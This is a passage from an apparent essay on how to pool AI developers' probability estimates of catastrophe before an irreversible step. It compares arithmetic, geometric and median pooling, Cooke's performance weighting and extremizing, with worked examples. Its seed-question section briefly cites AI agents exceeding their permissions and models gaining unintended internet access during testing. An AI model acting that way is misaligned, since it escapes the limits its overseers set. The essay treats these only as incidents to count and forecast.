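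A comment on the post gives a good counterexample to averaging probabilities. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about 1%, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another commenter replied with a case where ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the sequence's length that the chance is tiny, but the tenth looks up the sequence and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid. The ten estimates can be the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

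### Why average the log odds

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes log odds as units of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster's final log odds are the starting log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. If all forecasters start from the same place, averaging their final log odds gives the view of an imaginary forecaster whose evidence was as strong as theirs was on average. (Adding the evidence up would sometimes be better, which is the idea behind extremizing.)

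Neyman uses an example to show how averaging probabilities can lose information. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a 0.04% chance and the other two 49.98% each. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Anyone who trusts both should be almost sure that the monster is under the third bed. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed 49.98%, the same as each expert alone, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

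The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the developers update on shared evidence before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled figure afterwards. Suppose a public incident is three times as likely if the step is dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe as if it isn't. Each developer should then triple its odds, and the geometric mean of odds rises from a pooled risk of 1.02% to 2.99% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 7.1% if the developers update first and 7.7% if they pool first. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) points out that somebody can manipulate the group's opinion under such a rule by choosing when to disclose information.

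The arithmetic mean's inconsistency arises from holding the weights fixed. When the incident happens, it should also change how far the organiser trusts each developer. Suppose the incident has a 30% chance of occurring if the step is dangerous and a 10% chance otherwise. E thought danger more likely than the others did, so E also gave the incident a higher probability. If the organiser accordingly raises E's weight from 20% to 22.8% and lowers the others', the arithmetic mean comes to 7.7% in either order.

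A third argument comes from scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, matched each scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts with a pooling rule. For somebody who has only the estimates of A and E, the matching pooling rule gives the largest guaranteed improvement in score over picking one of the two at random. For the quadratic score, which is based on squared error, the matching rule is the arithmetic mean. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it is the geometric mean of odds.

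Neyman and Roughgarden add that choosing a score involves a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are quite different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the quadratic score. That seems to favour the geometric mean of odds for small risks, but the guarantee is of limited help because it gives equal weight to the cases where the catastrophe does and doesn't happen. A group that would lose 66 times what it stands to gain shouldn't weight them equally. For A and E, the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%, which improves the logarithmic score by 0.043 in either case. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, improves it by only 0.001 if the catastrophe doesn't happen, but by 1.62 if it does.

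### Noise or knowledge

Much of this dispute depends on why the developers' estimates differ. If they differ because of random errors in log odds, averaging the log odds roughly cancels those errors. The errors don't cancel in the arithmetic mean, because tripling a small probability adds more than dividing it by three subtracts. If the random errors follow a normal distribution and are as large as in the running example, the average estimate of a small risk will be about 4.5 times the true risk, and adding more developers won't reduce this bias.

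If the differences between estimates come from real knowledge, the geometric mean of odds misleads. Suppose a type of step leads to catastrophe 1% of the time. One developer has no special information and always says 1%. Another sees a warning sign in a tenth of cases and then says 9.1%, and otherwise says 0.1%. Both are calibrated. Over many cases the arithmetic mean averages 1%, matching the true rate. The geometric mean of odds averages only 0.59%, because it is too low when the sign appears and its estimates in the other cases aren't high enough to make up for it.

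In a later paper, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden defend the logarithmic pool by arguing that a calibrated expert who gives an outcome a 0.1% chance must have strong evidence against it. If another expert says 50%, the logarithmic pool gives about 3% and the linear pool about 25%, and they find the lower figure sensible. Their method for learning how much weight each expert deserves also assumes that the experts are at least roughly calibrated. Nobody can check that assumption for catastrophes, and without it a single overconfident expert can cause an unlimited loss.

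A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a case between these extremes. The experts see different amounts of the same stream of evidence, and nobody knows who has seen the most. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. In that simulation, though, every expert starts at 50%, so an estimate near zero is a sign that the expert has seen a lot of evidence. If the experts started at 0.1%, an estimate near zero would instead be a sign that the expert had seen nothing alarming, or no evidence at all.

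### Properties that no rule combines

| Property | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone gives the same figure, that is the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled figures for separate outcomes add up correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Common evidence has the same effect before and after pooling | Only if the weights change too | Yes | Yes, for one yes-or-no question and an odd number of developers |
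| The result gives the average of the developers' expected losses | Yes | No | No |
| One very low estimate can bring the result close to zero | No | Yes | No |
| One very high estimate can stop the step | Yes | Yes, if it is high enough | No |

Dietrich and List call the property in the top row "unanimity preservation". Rules with this seemingly obvious property fail to use private evidence, as in the earlier example of the five warning signs. None of these three rules can produce a result higher than the highest estimate.

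The rules conflict most in the row about adding up. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The median does worse, giving each 25%, for a total of 75%.

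The usual repair, which Dietrich and List include in their definition of geometric pooling, is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for every possible outcome and then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. But this makes the pooled probability of one outcome depend on how the organiser has divided up the rest. Suppose Developer F puts the risk of a catastrophe from biological weapons at 3% and from cyberattacks at 0.03%, while G says the reverse. Each puts the total at 3.03%, which is twice the threshold. Pooling the totals gives 3.03% under any of the three rules. But if the organiser applies geometric pooling to three outcomes (a biological catastrophe, a cyber catastrophe and neither), the two catastrophes together get only 0.61%, and the group would approve a step that both members think is too dangerous.

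The arithmetic mean gives 3.03% either way. It has what Dietrich and List call "eventwise independence", meaning that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave that event. They cite a theorem from the early 1980s that, where there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling has eventwise independence, preserves unanimity and gives probabilities that add up. With fixed weights, however, the result can depend on whether common evidence arrives before or after pooling, unless one expert has all the weight. So a group cannot fully protect its pooled figures from both a biased choice of questions and the timing of evidence.

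Dietrich and List think the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure but not on epistemic grounds, and they prefer geometric pooling when everybody has the same information. Geometric pooling therefore suits five developers who have read the same assessor's summary and interpret it differently, but it works less well if only one of them has understood the summary.

The theorem doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, which has only two outcomes, so much of the conflict disappears. An organiser who wants to use the geometric mean of odds should therefore pool estimates of one agreed total and fix the question before seeing any answers.

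### What forecasting records show

The rules produced these average scores on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. All the questions had known answers, and half had at least 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would give a squared error of 0.25.

| Rule | Squared error, all forecasts equal | Squared error, more weight on recent forecasts | Logarithmic loss, more weight on recent forecasts |
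|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds did best by each measure, though giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than switching rules did. Before 2020 the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were clearly too close to 50%. The geometric mean of odds usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, so part of its lead may come from correcting some of that underconfidence. The crowd later became better calibrated, and on a more recent set of 330 questions the lead was smaller, with squared errors of 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the arithmetic mean.

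Other data are mixed. Neyman cites a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, as evidence that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, found the opposite in its own data. The arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean of the probabilities and a whole family of averages of the odds, however many forecasts were combined.

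*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reports an experiment in which ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, answered 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Each person chose an answer and gave a probability of at least 50% that it was right. Seaver used a quadratic score on which higher is better and always giving 50% earns 0.5. Before discussion, individuals averaged 0.494, slightly below that baseline. Pooling their probabilities with equal weights raised the score to 0.562 with the arithmetic mean and 0.570 with a geometric mean. After discussion, the arithmetic mean scored higher, at 0.577 against 0.557, but Seaver found no significant overall difference between the two rules. The arithmetic mean was well calibrated before discussion, and the geometric mean gave more extreme probabilities.

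These comparisons provide little evidence about how the rules perform for a risk near one in 1,000. Most of the forecasts were probably between 5% and 95%, where the rules often give nearly the same result. Forecasts of 30% and 60% have an arithmetic mean of 45% and a geometric mean of odds of 44.5%. For 0.1% and 10%, the results are 5.05% and 1.04%, a nearly fivefold difference. The scale in the Metaculus comparison started at 1%, so forecasters could not have entered the estimates of Developers A and B.

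It also takes a very long time to tell good rules from bad ones when the events are rare. If each of 3,000 independent questions had a true risk of one in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Until one does, the rule that gives the lowest probabilities will have the best score. So a long run of questions on which nothing went wrong would favour the geometric mean of odds over the arithmetic mean, even if the geometric mean gave probabilities that were much too low.

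### Which rule for which estimate

The arithmetic mean is probably the best default for deciding whether to take an irreversible step. The developers have no track record on catastrophes to show whose low estimate deserves trust, and the expected loss depends on the probability itself. One badly mistaken pessimist can block a good step, but this does less harm when the group can ask for the pessimist's reasons and reconsider later, as it can after refusing a release but not after making one. The organiser should still check the estimates for clerical errors before pooling them, because a misplaced decimal point in a high estimate could decide the outcome.

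The geometric mean of odds is better suited to estimates from people who have good records on questions of similar difficulty, have seen the same evidence, and differ mainly through random error. A group might use it to track its view of a risk from month to month, when it wants a steady best guess and no irreversible decision depends on how high the estimate is. When the estimates come from rival companies, the method needs a minimum permitted estimate, because otherwise the most optimistic company can lower the combined figure almost as far as it likes.

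The median makes most sense for large panels, where some answers are bound to be careless and nobody has time to question everyone. With five developers, it discards too much information. It is still useful as a warning, because a mean far above the median shows that the decision depends on a minority of the estimates. Earthquake hazard specialists have also disagreed about whether to use the mean or the median, since their estimates are just as lopsided.

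The developers should agree on a rule before they see one another's estimates. Once they have seen them, A, B and C would have a reason to argue for the median, and D and E for the arithmetic mean.

In the running example, the rules disagree only because of E's estimate of 10%. The other four estimates average 0.9%. The weighted arithmetic mean reaches 1.5% when E has a weight of about 6.6% and the others share the rest equally. Equal weighting gives E 20%. To justify going ahead on this basis, the group would need grounds for thinking that E is less than a third as likely to be right as equal weighting implies.

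## Weighting developers by their record on test questions

A developer's record on checkable questions is one possible reason to depart from equal weights. A poor record could justify cutting Developer E's weight from 20% towards 6.6%, the weight at which the group would go ahead, and a good record would be a reason to keep it at 20% or raise it.

The best-tested way to turn such a record into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced in the late 1980s. Scientists have used it to advise on the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and to study food-borne disease for the World Health Organization.

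### How the classical model works

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, describes the procedure:

1. The organiser writes seed questions from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. Ten is the usual number.
2. For each question, every expert gives three quantiles: a value the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
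3. The organiser counts how many true answers fell into each bin and calculates a calibration score.
4. The organiser calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.
6. The organiser uses these weights to take an arithmetic mean of the experts' answers to the real question.

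The calibration score comes from a statistical test. With *N* seed questions, let *s* be the share of true answers in a bin and *p* the probability of that bin. The test statistic is

2*N* × (*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)),

which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The score is the chance that an expert with accurate quantiles would get a statistic at least this large through bad luck. The organiser reads that chance from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough guide with ten questions.

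For the information score, let *r* be the fraction of the plausible range that a bin covers. The score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four bins, and the organiser averages it over all the questions. An expert can raise this score just by giving narrow ranges. Cooke accepts this because calibration largely determines the product of the two scores. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores differ only by small multiples.

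Squared error would be a simpler way to score a record, but it can favour a different expert. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) compares two imaginary forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain. The first forecaster's probabilities exactly match how often it rains. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains on 1% of days, and when the probability is above 50%, it rains on 99%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better squared-error score. That forecaster is more useful for planning a picnic, but developers who compare a probability with a fixed threshold need the number itself to be right, which is a reason to put calibration first.

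### An example with three developers

Developers A, C and E answer ten seed questions. For one, they estimate the percentage of attempts in which outside testers got round a model's safeguards. The correct answer is 38%. For simplicity, suppose that the plausible range is 0 to 100% and that each developer's ranges are equally narrow on the other nine questions.

| Developer | Quantiles for this question | True answers in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
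|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28%, 30%, 33% | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 | 2.40 | 0.020 |
| C | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.585 |
| E | 10%, 35%, 70% | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.079 |

Four of the ten answers were above A's highest quantile, when A should have expected one at most. With a cut-off of 0.05, A gets no weight, C gets 88% and E gets 12%. A, C and E estimate the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, so the pooled risk falls from 3.7% with equal weights to 2.1%, and the group should still stop.

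The choice of cut-off could reverse that. The organiser normally tries every cut-off, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool scores best. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. If only C had any weight, the pooled risk would be 1% and the group would go ahead.

The weights are also sensitive to single questions. If one true answer had been just above C's highest quantile instead of just below it, C's calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.24, and the pooled risk would have been 3.5%.

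### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights naturally look good on the questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well they do on other questions, and whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to answer the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which chance alone would produce about one time in five.

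Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that Clemen's test is biased, because removing a question favours the experts who answered it badly. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads in five of ten flips. If weights depend on how well each expert fits the flips, the two experts get equal weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert fits the remaining nine flips four times as well as the second, so the pool gives heads 68%, although the flip it has to predict is a tail. Cooke instead took 13 studies with many seed questions, set the weights on half of each study's questions and tested them on the other half. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

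Later tests used more data. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from after 2006. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) updated the analysis in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

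Performance weights therefore still do better than equal weights on new questions, but mostly because they give much narrower, more informative ranges. Their calibration was worse, with an average score on new questions that Cooke and colleagues put at 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Narrow ranges are valuable to an engineer who needs a usable range for a dyke's failure rate. Developers who need one probability of catastrophe gain less from them and would rather not lose calibration to get them. Performance weighting also modestly improved the central estimates; the equally weighted pool's errors were about 1.13 times as large.

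Experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel to see how much of the variation luck could explain. If luck explained all of it, the real panel's average calibration score would be expected to fall in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Measuring one expert's skill on a handful of questions is much harder than showing that skill exists. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight under at least one selection of 13 of those questions. For seven of the eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used.

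### Seed questions for AI developers

Good seed questions resemble the real question. Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining the experiment that would settle the real question, then looking for related measurements that somebody has made but not published. An assessor with access to several AI companies would have many such measurements.

| Seed question | Who has the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
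| In what share of attempts did testers get round a named model's safeguards? | An outside evaluator with unpublished results | The model's developer may already know |
| How often did AI agents at four companies exceed their permissions last quarter? | An assessor with access to all four | Companies detect and count incidents differently |
| How many confirmed cyberattacks last year used a named model with published weights? | A security agency | Many attacks go unnoticed |
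| When will a model with published weights match today's best score on a named cybersecurity test? | Nobody yet | The answer may take a year or more, and depends on the general pace of AI |

A good seed question for Anthropic's rivals would have been how many times AI models had unintended internet access in the company's cybersecurity testing, asked before anyone published the figure. Seed questions should ask for numbers, since METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey included its coarse answer options.

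The mix of questions matters at least as much as the number. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. A developer that could choose the questions could therefore raise its own score considerably. An outside assessor should choose them and fix the list before anyone answers.

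The calibration test treats seed questions as independent, but their answers can share a cause. If AI advances faster than everybody expected, for example, the true answers to all the questions about capabilities will be higher than the experts' estimates. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strong dependence, the standard test failed as many as 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have failed 5%. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

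Correcting the scores for this did not improve the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations, because a test that is too harsh on everyone can still rank people correctly. But the test is harshest on calibrated experts with little inside information, since they are the most exposed to the common surprise. Among AI developers, those would be the rivals who have to judge a model from outside.

A developer may also be reliable about one subject and not another. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of AI models and found that separate weights for each subject gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. An organiser could score developers separately on safeguards, misuse and capabilities, though each score would then be based on fewer questions.

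### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody has yet run such a test among AI developers, but several groups have a record of forecasting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
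| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. Todd suggests that anyone who took what the leaders promised within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. Weights based on this record would favour company leaders over superforecasters.

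The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much such a record is worth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that subject experts assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks, while superforecasters assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the three results were independent, multiplying the ratios of these probabilities would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But all three depended on how fast language models improved, and if they amount to one observation, they favour the experts by only two or three to one. The experts also led only on some subjects. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports overall parity between the two groups.

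Skill at forecasting capabilities should partly carry over to forecasting harm, because someone who thinks AI won't be able to do something dangerous for decades will underestimate the risk if it can do so next year. But harm also depends on who misuses the capability, how well safeguards work and how society responds. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they greatly underestimated how fast the technology would advance. A company leader's success in predicting the pace of progress is therefore not evidence that the company's safeguards will hold.

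If the developers have estimated the parts of the risk separately, the organiser can weight the developers by their record on capabilities questions for the capabilities part alone, and equally for the other parts. Even then, developers may forecast less well on unfamiliar types of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. The first kind Alexander lists is conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, and a risk estimate for an irreversible step answers a question of this kind.

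### How many cases a small risk needs

The classical model tests whether about one true answer in 20 falls below an expert's lowest quantile and about one in 20 above the highest. An expert can pass and still be wrong by a factor of ten about an event with a probability of one in 1,000. An organiser would need a long run of comparable steps with known outcomes to check for such errors directly.

Suppose a developer claims that steps of a certain kind carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but the true risk is 1%. The chance of no catastrophe in *n* independent steps is 0.999^*n* under the developer's estimate and 0.99^*n* at the true risk.

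| Cases without a catastrophe | Chance if the risk is 0.1% | Chance if the risk is 1% | How strongly the record favours 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 300 | 74.1% | 4.9% | 15 to 1 |

If the true risk is 1% per step, a record with no catastrophes becomes surprising only after about 300 steps, and even then it has a 5% chance of occurring. Ten uneventful releases therefore hardly favour the lower estimate. No sensible group would collect the evidence on purpose, since 300 steps at a 1% risk would cause three catastrophes on average.

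Even ordinary forecasting records can fail to separate two skilled teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large 94% of the time.

Precursors are easier to test because they happen more often. If a developer claims a 0.5% chance of a serious security breach after each release and the true figure is 5%, a record with no breaches becomes unlikely after about 59 releases. The organiser would still have to judge how often such a breach leads to catastrophe, without a record to test that judgement against.

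### The developer about to act

The developer that wants to take the step has usually tested its own model far more than its rivals have, but it also stands to gain the most from a low estimate. Suppose Developer A, which puts the risk at 0.1%, is about to publish its model's weights. If the five developers gave A's estimate half the weight because of its knowledge and split the rest equally among the other four, the pooled risk would fall from 2.72% to 1.74%. If A's share were about 57%, the pooled risk would drop below the threshold, and A would in effect have approved its own step.

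One version of the classical model calculates the information score separately for each question, so experts who feel well informed about a question can gain weight on that question by giving a narrower range. This is a reasonable way for disinterested scientists to signal what they know, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could give narrow ranges just to gain influence.

Clemen's question about honesty is also more serious here. Cooke designed the scoring so that, over many questions, experts do best by stating what they believe, but this incentive applies only to the seed questions. Nobody will score an estimate of a catastrophe that does not happen, so a developer can answer the seed questions honestly, receive a high weight, and then understate the risk that matters. In the three-developer example, if C had 88% of the weight and reported 0.1% instead of its true 1%, the pooled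 risk would fall from 2.1% to 1.3%. With equal weights, the same lie would lower it only from 3.7% to 3.4%.

An organiser can measure developers' knowledge and bias together by having each of them predict the results of outside tests on all their models before the tests run. Suppose that over 20 tests a model's own developer predicts more accurately than its rivals 14 times, but predicts too few safeguard failures 16 times. An unbiased forecaster would predict too few failures that often less than 1% of the time. The developer evidently knows more than its rivals but is also too optimistic, so the organiser should rely more on its evidence, passed on by the outside assessor, than on its estimate. If the acting developer reports a higher risk than its rivals do, though, its estimate deserves extra weight, because it has good information and no obvious reason to exaggerate.

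### Choosing the weights

| Weights | A (0.1%) | C (1%) | E (10%) | Pooled risk | Pooled risk if C says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.70% | 3.40% |
| Performance, no cut-off | 2.9% | 85.5% | 11.6% | 2.02% | 1.25% |
| Performance, C alone above the cut-off | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Access, with A about to act | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.80% | 2.58% |
| Half equal, half performance without a cut-off | 18.1% | 59.4% | 22.5% | 2.86% | 2.32% |

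Equal weights are the safest starting point for rival companies, and earthquake studies for nuclear regulators usually start with them too. They require no track record and give the companies nothing to dispute, but they ignore real differences in skill. Performance weights account for those differences, but the weights themselves contain errors. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that these errors make weights calculated to be optimal do worse than equal ones.

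If the developers have a good set of seed questions, they should probably leave out the cut-off. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without an optimised cut-off clearly beat equal weights on new questions, while performance weights with one did little or no better than equal weights. Averaging the performance weights with equal weights would limit the damage from a few unlucky questions or from a dishonest developer with the most weight. In the table, this mixture keeps the pooled risk above 1.5% even when C lies.

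For Developers A to E, results on ten seed questions could justify moving E's weight somewhat from 20%, but hardly to below 6.6% when that change alone would lead to the step being approved, because one different answer can change a developer's calibration score by a factor of almost three.

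## Extremizing when developers share most of their evidence

However the developers are weighted, the pooled figure falls between the lowest and highest estimates. Their combined evidence may support a figure outside that range, or at least one further from where they all started. Extremizing is meant to correct for this, since each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. The organiser pools the estimates and then moves the result further from a reference point. For Developers A to E, the same correction can turn a pooled risk of 1.02% into 0.10% or 3.2%, depending on the reference point.

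### Why an average can be too moderate

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) describes two forecasters predicting the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, for which every long-run share of heads between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The chance of heads is 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after one head. Each forecaster sees one toss come up heads, so both say 2/3, and their average is 2/3. That average is right if they watched the same toss. If they saw different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice in two tosses, and the estimate should be 3/4. As with the five warning signs, the reports alone don't show which case it is.

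The size of the correction also depends on the question. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and tosses it, and the forecasters estimate the chance that it has two heads. Each head doubles the odds, so the probability is 2/3 after one head and 4/5 after heads on two different tosses.

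*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two causes of overly moderate averages. The first is random error, which makes the arithmetic mean too high when the probabilities are small, as in the comparison of pooling rules, and too low when they are large. Random error doesn't distort the median in this way or, arguably, the mean of the log odds. The second is that forecasters who know they lack part of the evidence sensibly keep their estimates moderate, although the group as a whole knows more than any member. This makes the mean, the median and the mean log odds all too moderate.

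For a small risk, random error and incomplete information can call for opposite corrections. If random error has made the developers' arithmetic mean of 2.72% too high, the organiser should lower it. But if they all started from 0.1% and each has since found part of the evidence of danger, their combined evidence supports a figure higher than the mean. Baron and colleagues suggest that comparing the mean with the median can help distinguish the two causes. Here the mean is far above the median of 1%, which could reflect either random error or one developer knowing something the others don't.

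Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of differing, calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. In the earlier example, one calibrated developer always says 1%, while the other says 9.1% after a warning sign and 0.1% otherwise. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05% when the sign appears and 0.55% when it doesn't. The better-informed developer's figures are right in both cases, and doubling the average's distance from the 1% base rate recovers them exactly.

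### The choice of reference point

To extremize the geometric mean of odds, the organiser needs the mean of the log odds, *m*, a reference point, *r*, also in log odds, and a factor, *d*:

pooled log odds = *r* + *d*(*m* − *r*).

A factor of 1 changes nothing. A larger factor extremizes the result, and a smaller one anti-extremizes it, moving it back towards the reference point.

The five developers' mean log odds are −4.58. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 from even odds, which have a log odds of 0, gives −6.87, or a risk of 0.10%. Extremizing by the same factor from a prior of 0.1%, which has a log odds of −6.91, increases the mean's distance above the prior from 2.33 to 3.49. The result is −3.41, or a risk of 3.2%.

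| Reference point | Pooled risk with a factor of 1.5 | Decision at a 1.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% | go |
| 5% | 0.45% | go |
| 1% | 1.03% | go |
| 0.5% | 1.45% | go |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | stop |
| 0.01% | 9.4% | stop |

With this factor, the group should stop if the reference point is below about 0.47%.

Many published methods push the average towards the nearer end of the scale, in effect using 50% as the reference point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, criticise earlier methods for assuming a prior of one half or leaving the prior out. Satopää and Ungar illustrate the problem with a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should move the figure up. Pushing it towards zero would treat those signs as evidence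 of a dry day.

A 50% risk is a poor reference point for developers, because nobody starts out thinking that an arbitrary software release has a 50% chance of killing a million people. But there is no base rate to replace it, because the catastrophe has never happened. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) describe one aggregator that uses the forecasters' "common prior", a probability based on information they share. This is a more practical choice, because an organiser can ask the developers what risk they would assign using only the evidence they all have. Satopää's team had to assume 50% because forecasters in the tournaments it analysed did not routinely report such a figure.

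### How overlap determines the factor

In the partial-information model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, many small pieces of evidence count for or against an event, which happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. Forecasts differ only because the forecasters used different pieces. Two people who read the same report but concentrate on different parts of it count as having different evidence.

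Suppose each of *n* forecasters uses a fraction *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction *λ* of their evidence in common. The right factor is then

*d* = *g*√(1 − *δ*)/√(1 − *gδ*), where *g* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*λ*).

Here *g* is roughly the number of separate bodies of evidence in the group, ranging from 1 when all the evidence overlaps to *n* when none does. The square roots adjust for how much of the whole pool the group has seen, since a group that has seen most of it can be more certain. With five forecasters who each use a tenth of the pool, the factor is 6.7 with no overlap, 1.7 when half the evidence overlaps and 1.09 when 90% does. The model measures distance from 50% on a scale that is based on the normal distribution and behaves much like log odds.

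Lichtendahl and colleagues allow for other priors and get the same *g* for experts who are equally well informed and equally correlated. As a rough guide, an organiser could use *g* alone as the factor in log odds. The following results assume that Developers A to E all started from 0.1%.

| Share of evidence in common | Separate bodies of evidence, *g* | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.02% |
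| 90% | 1.09 | 1.24% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.8% |
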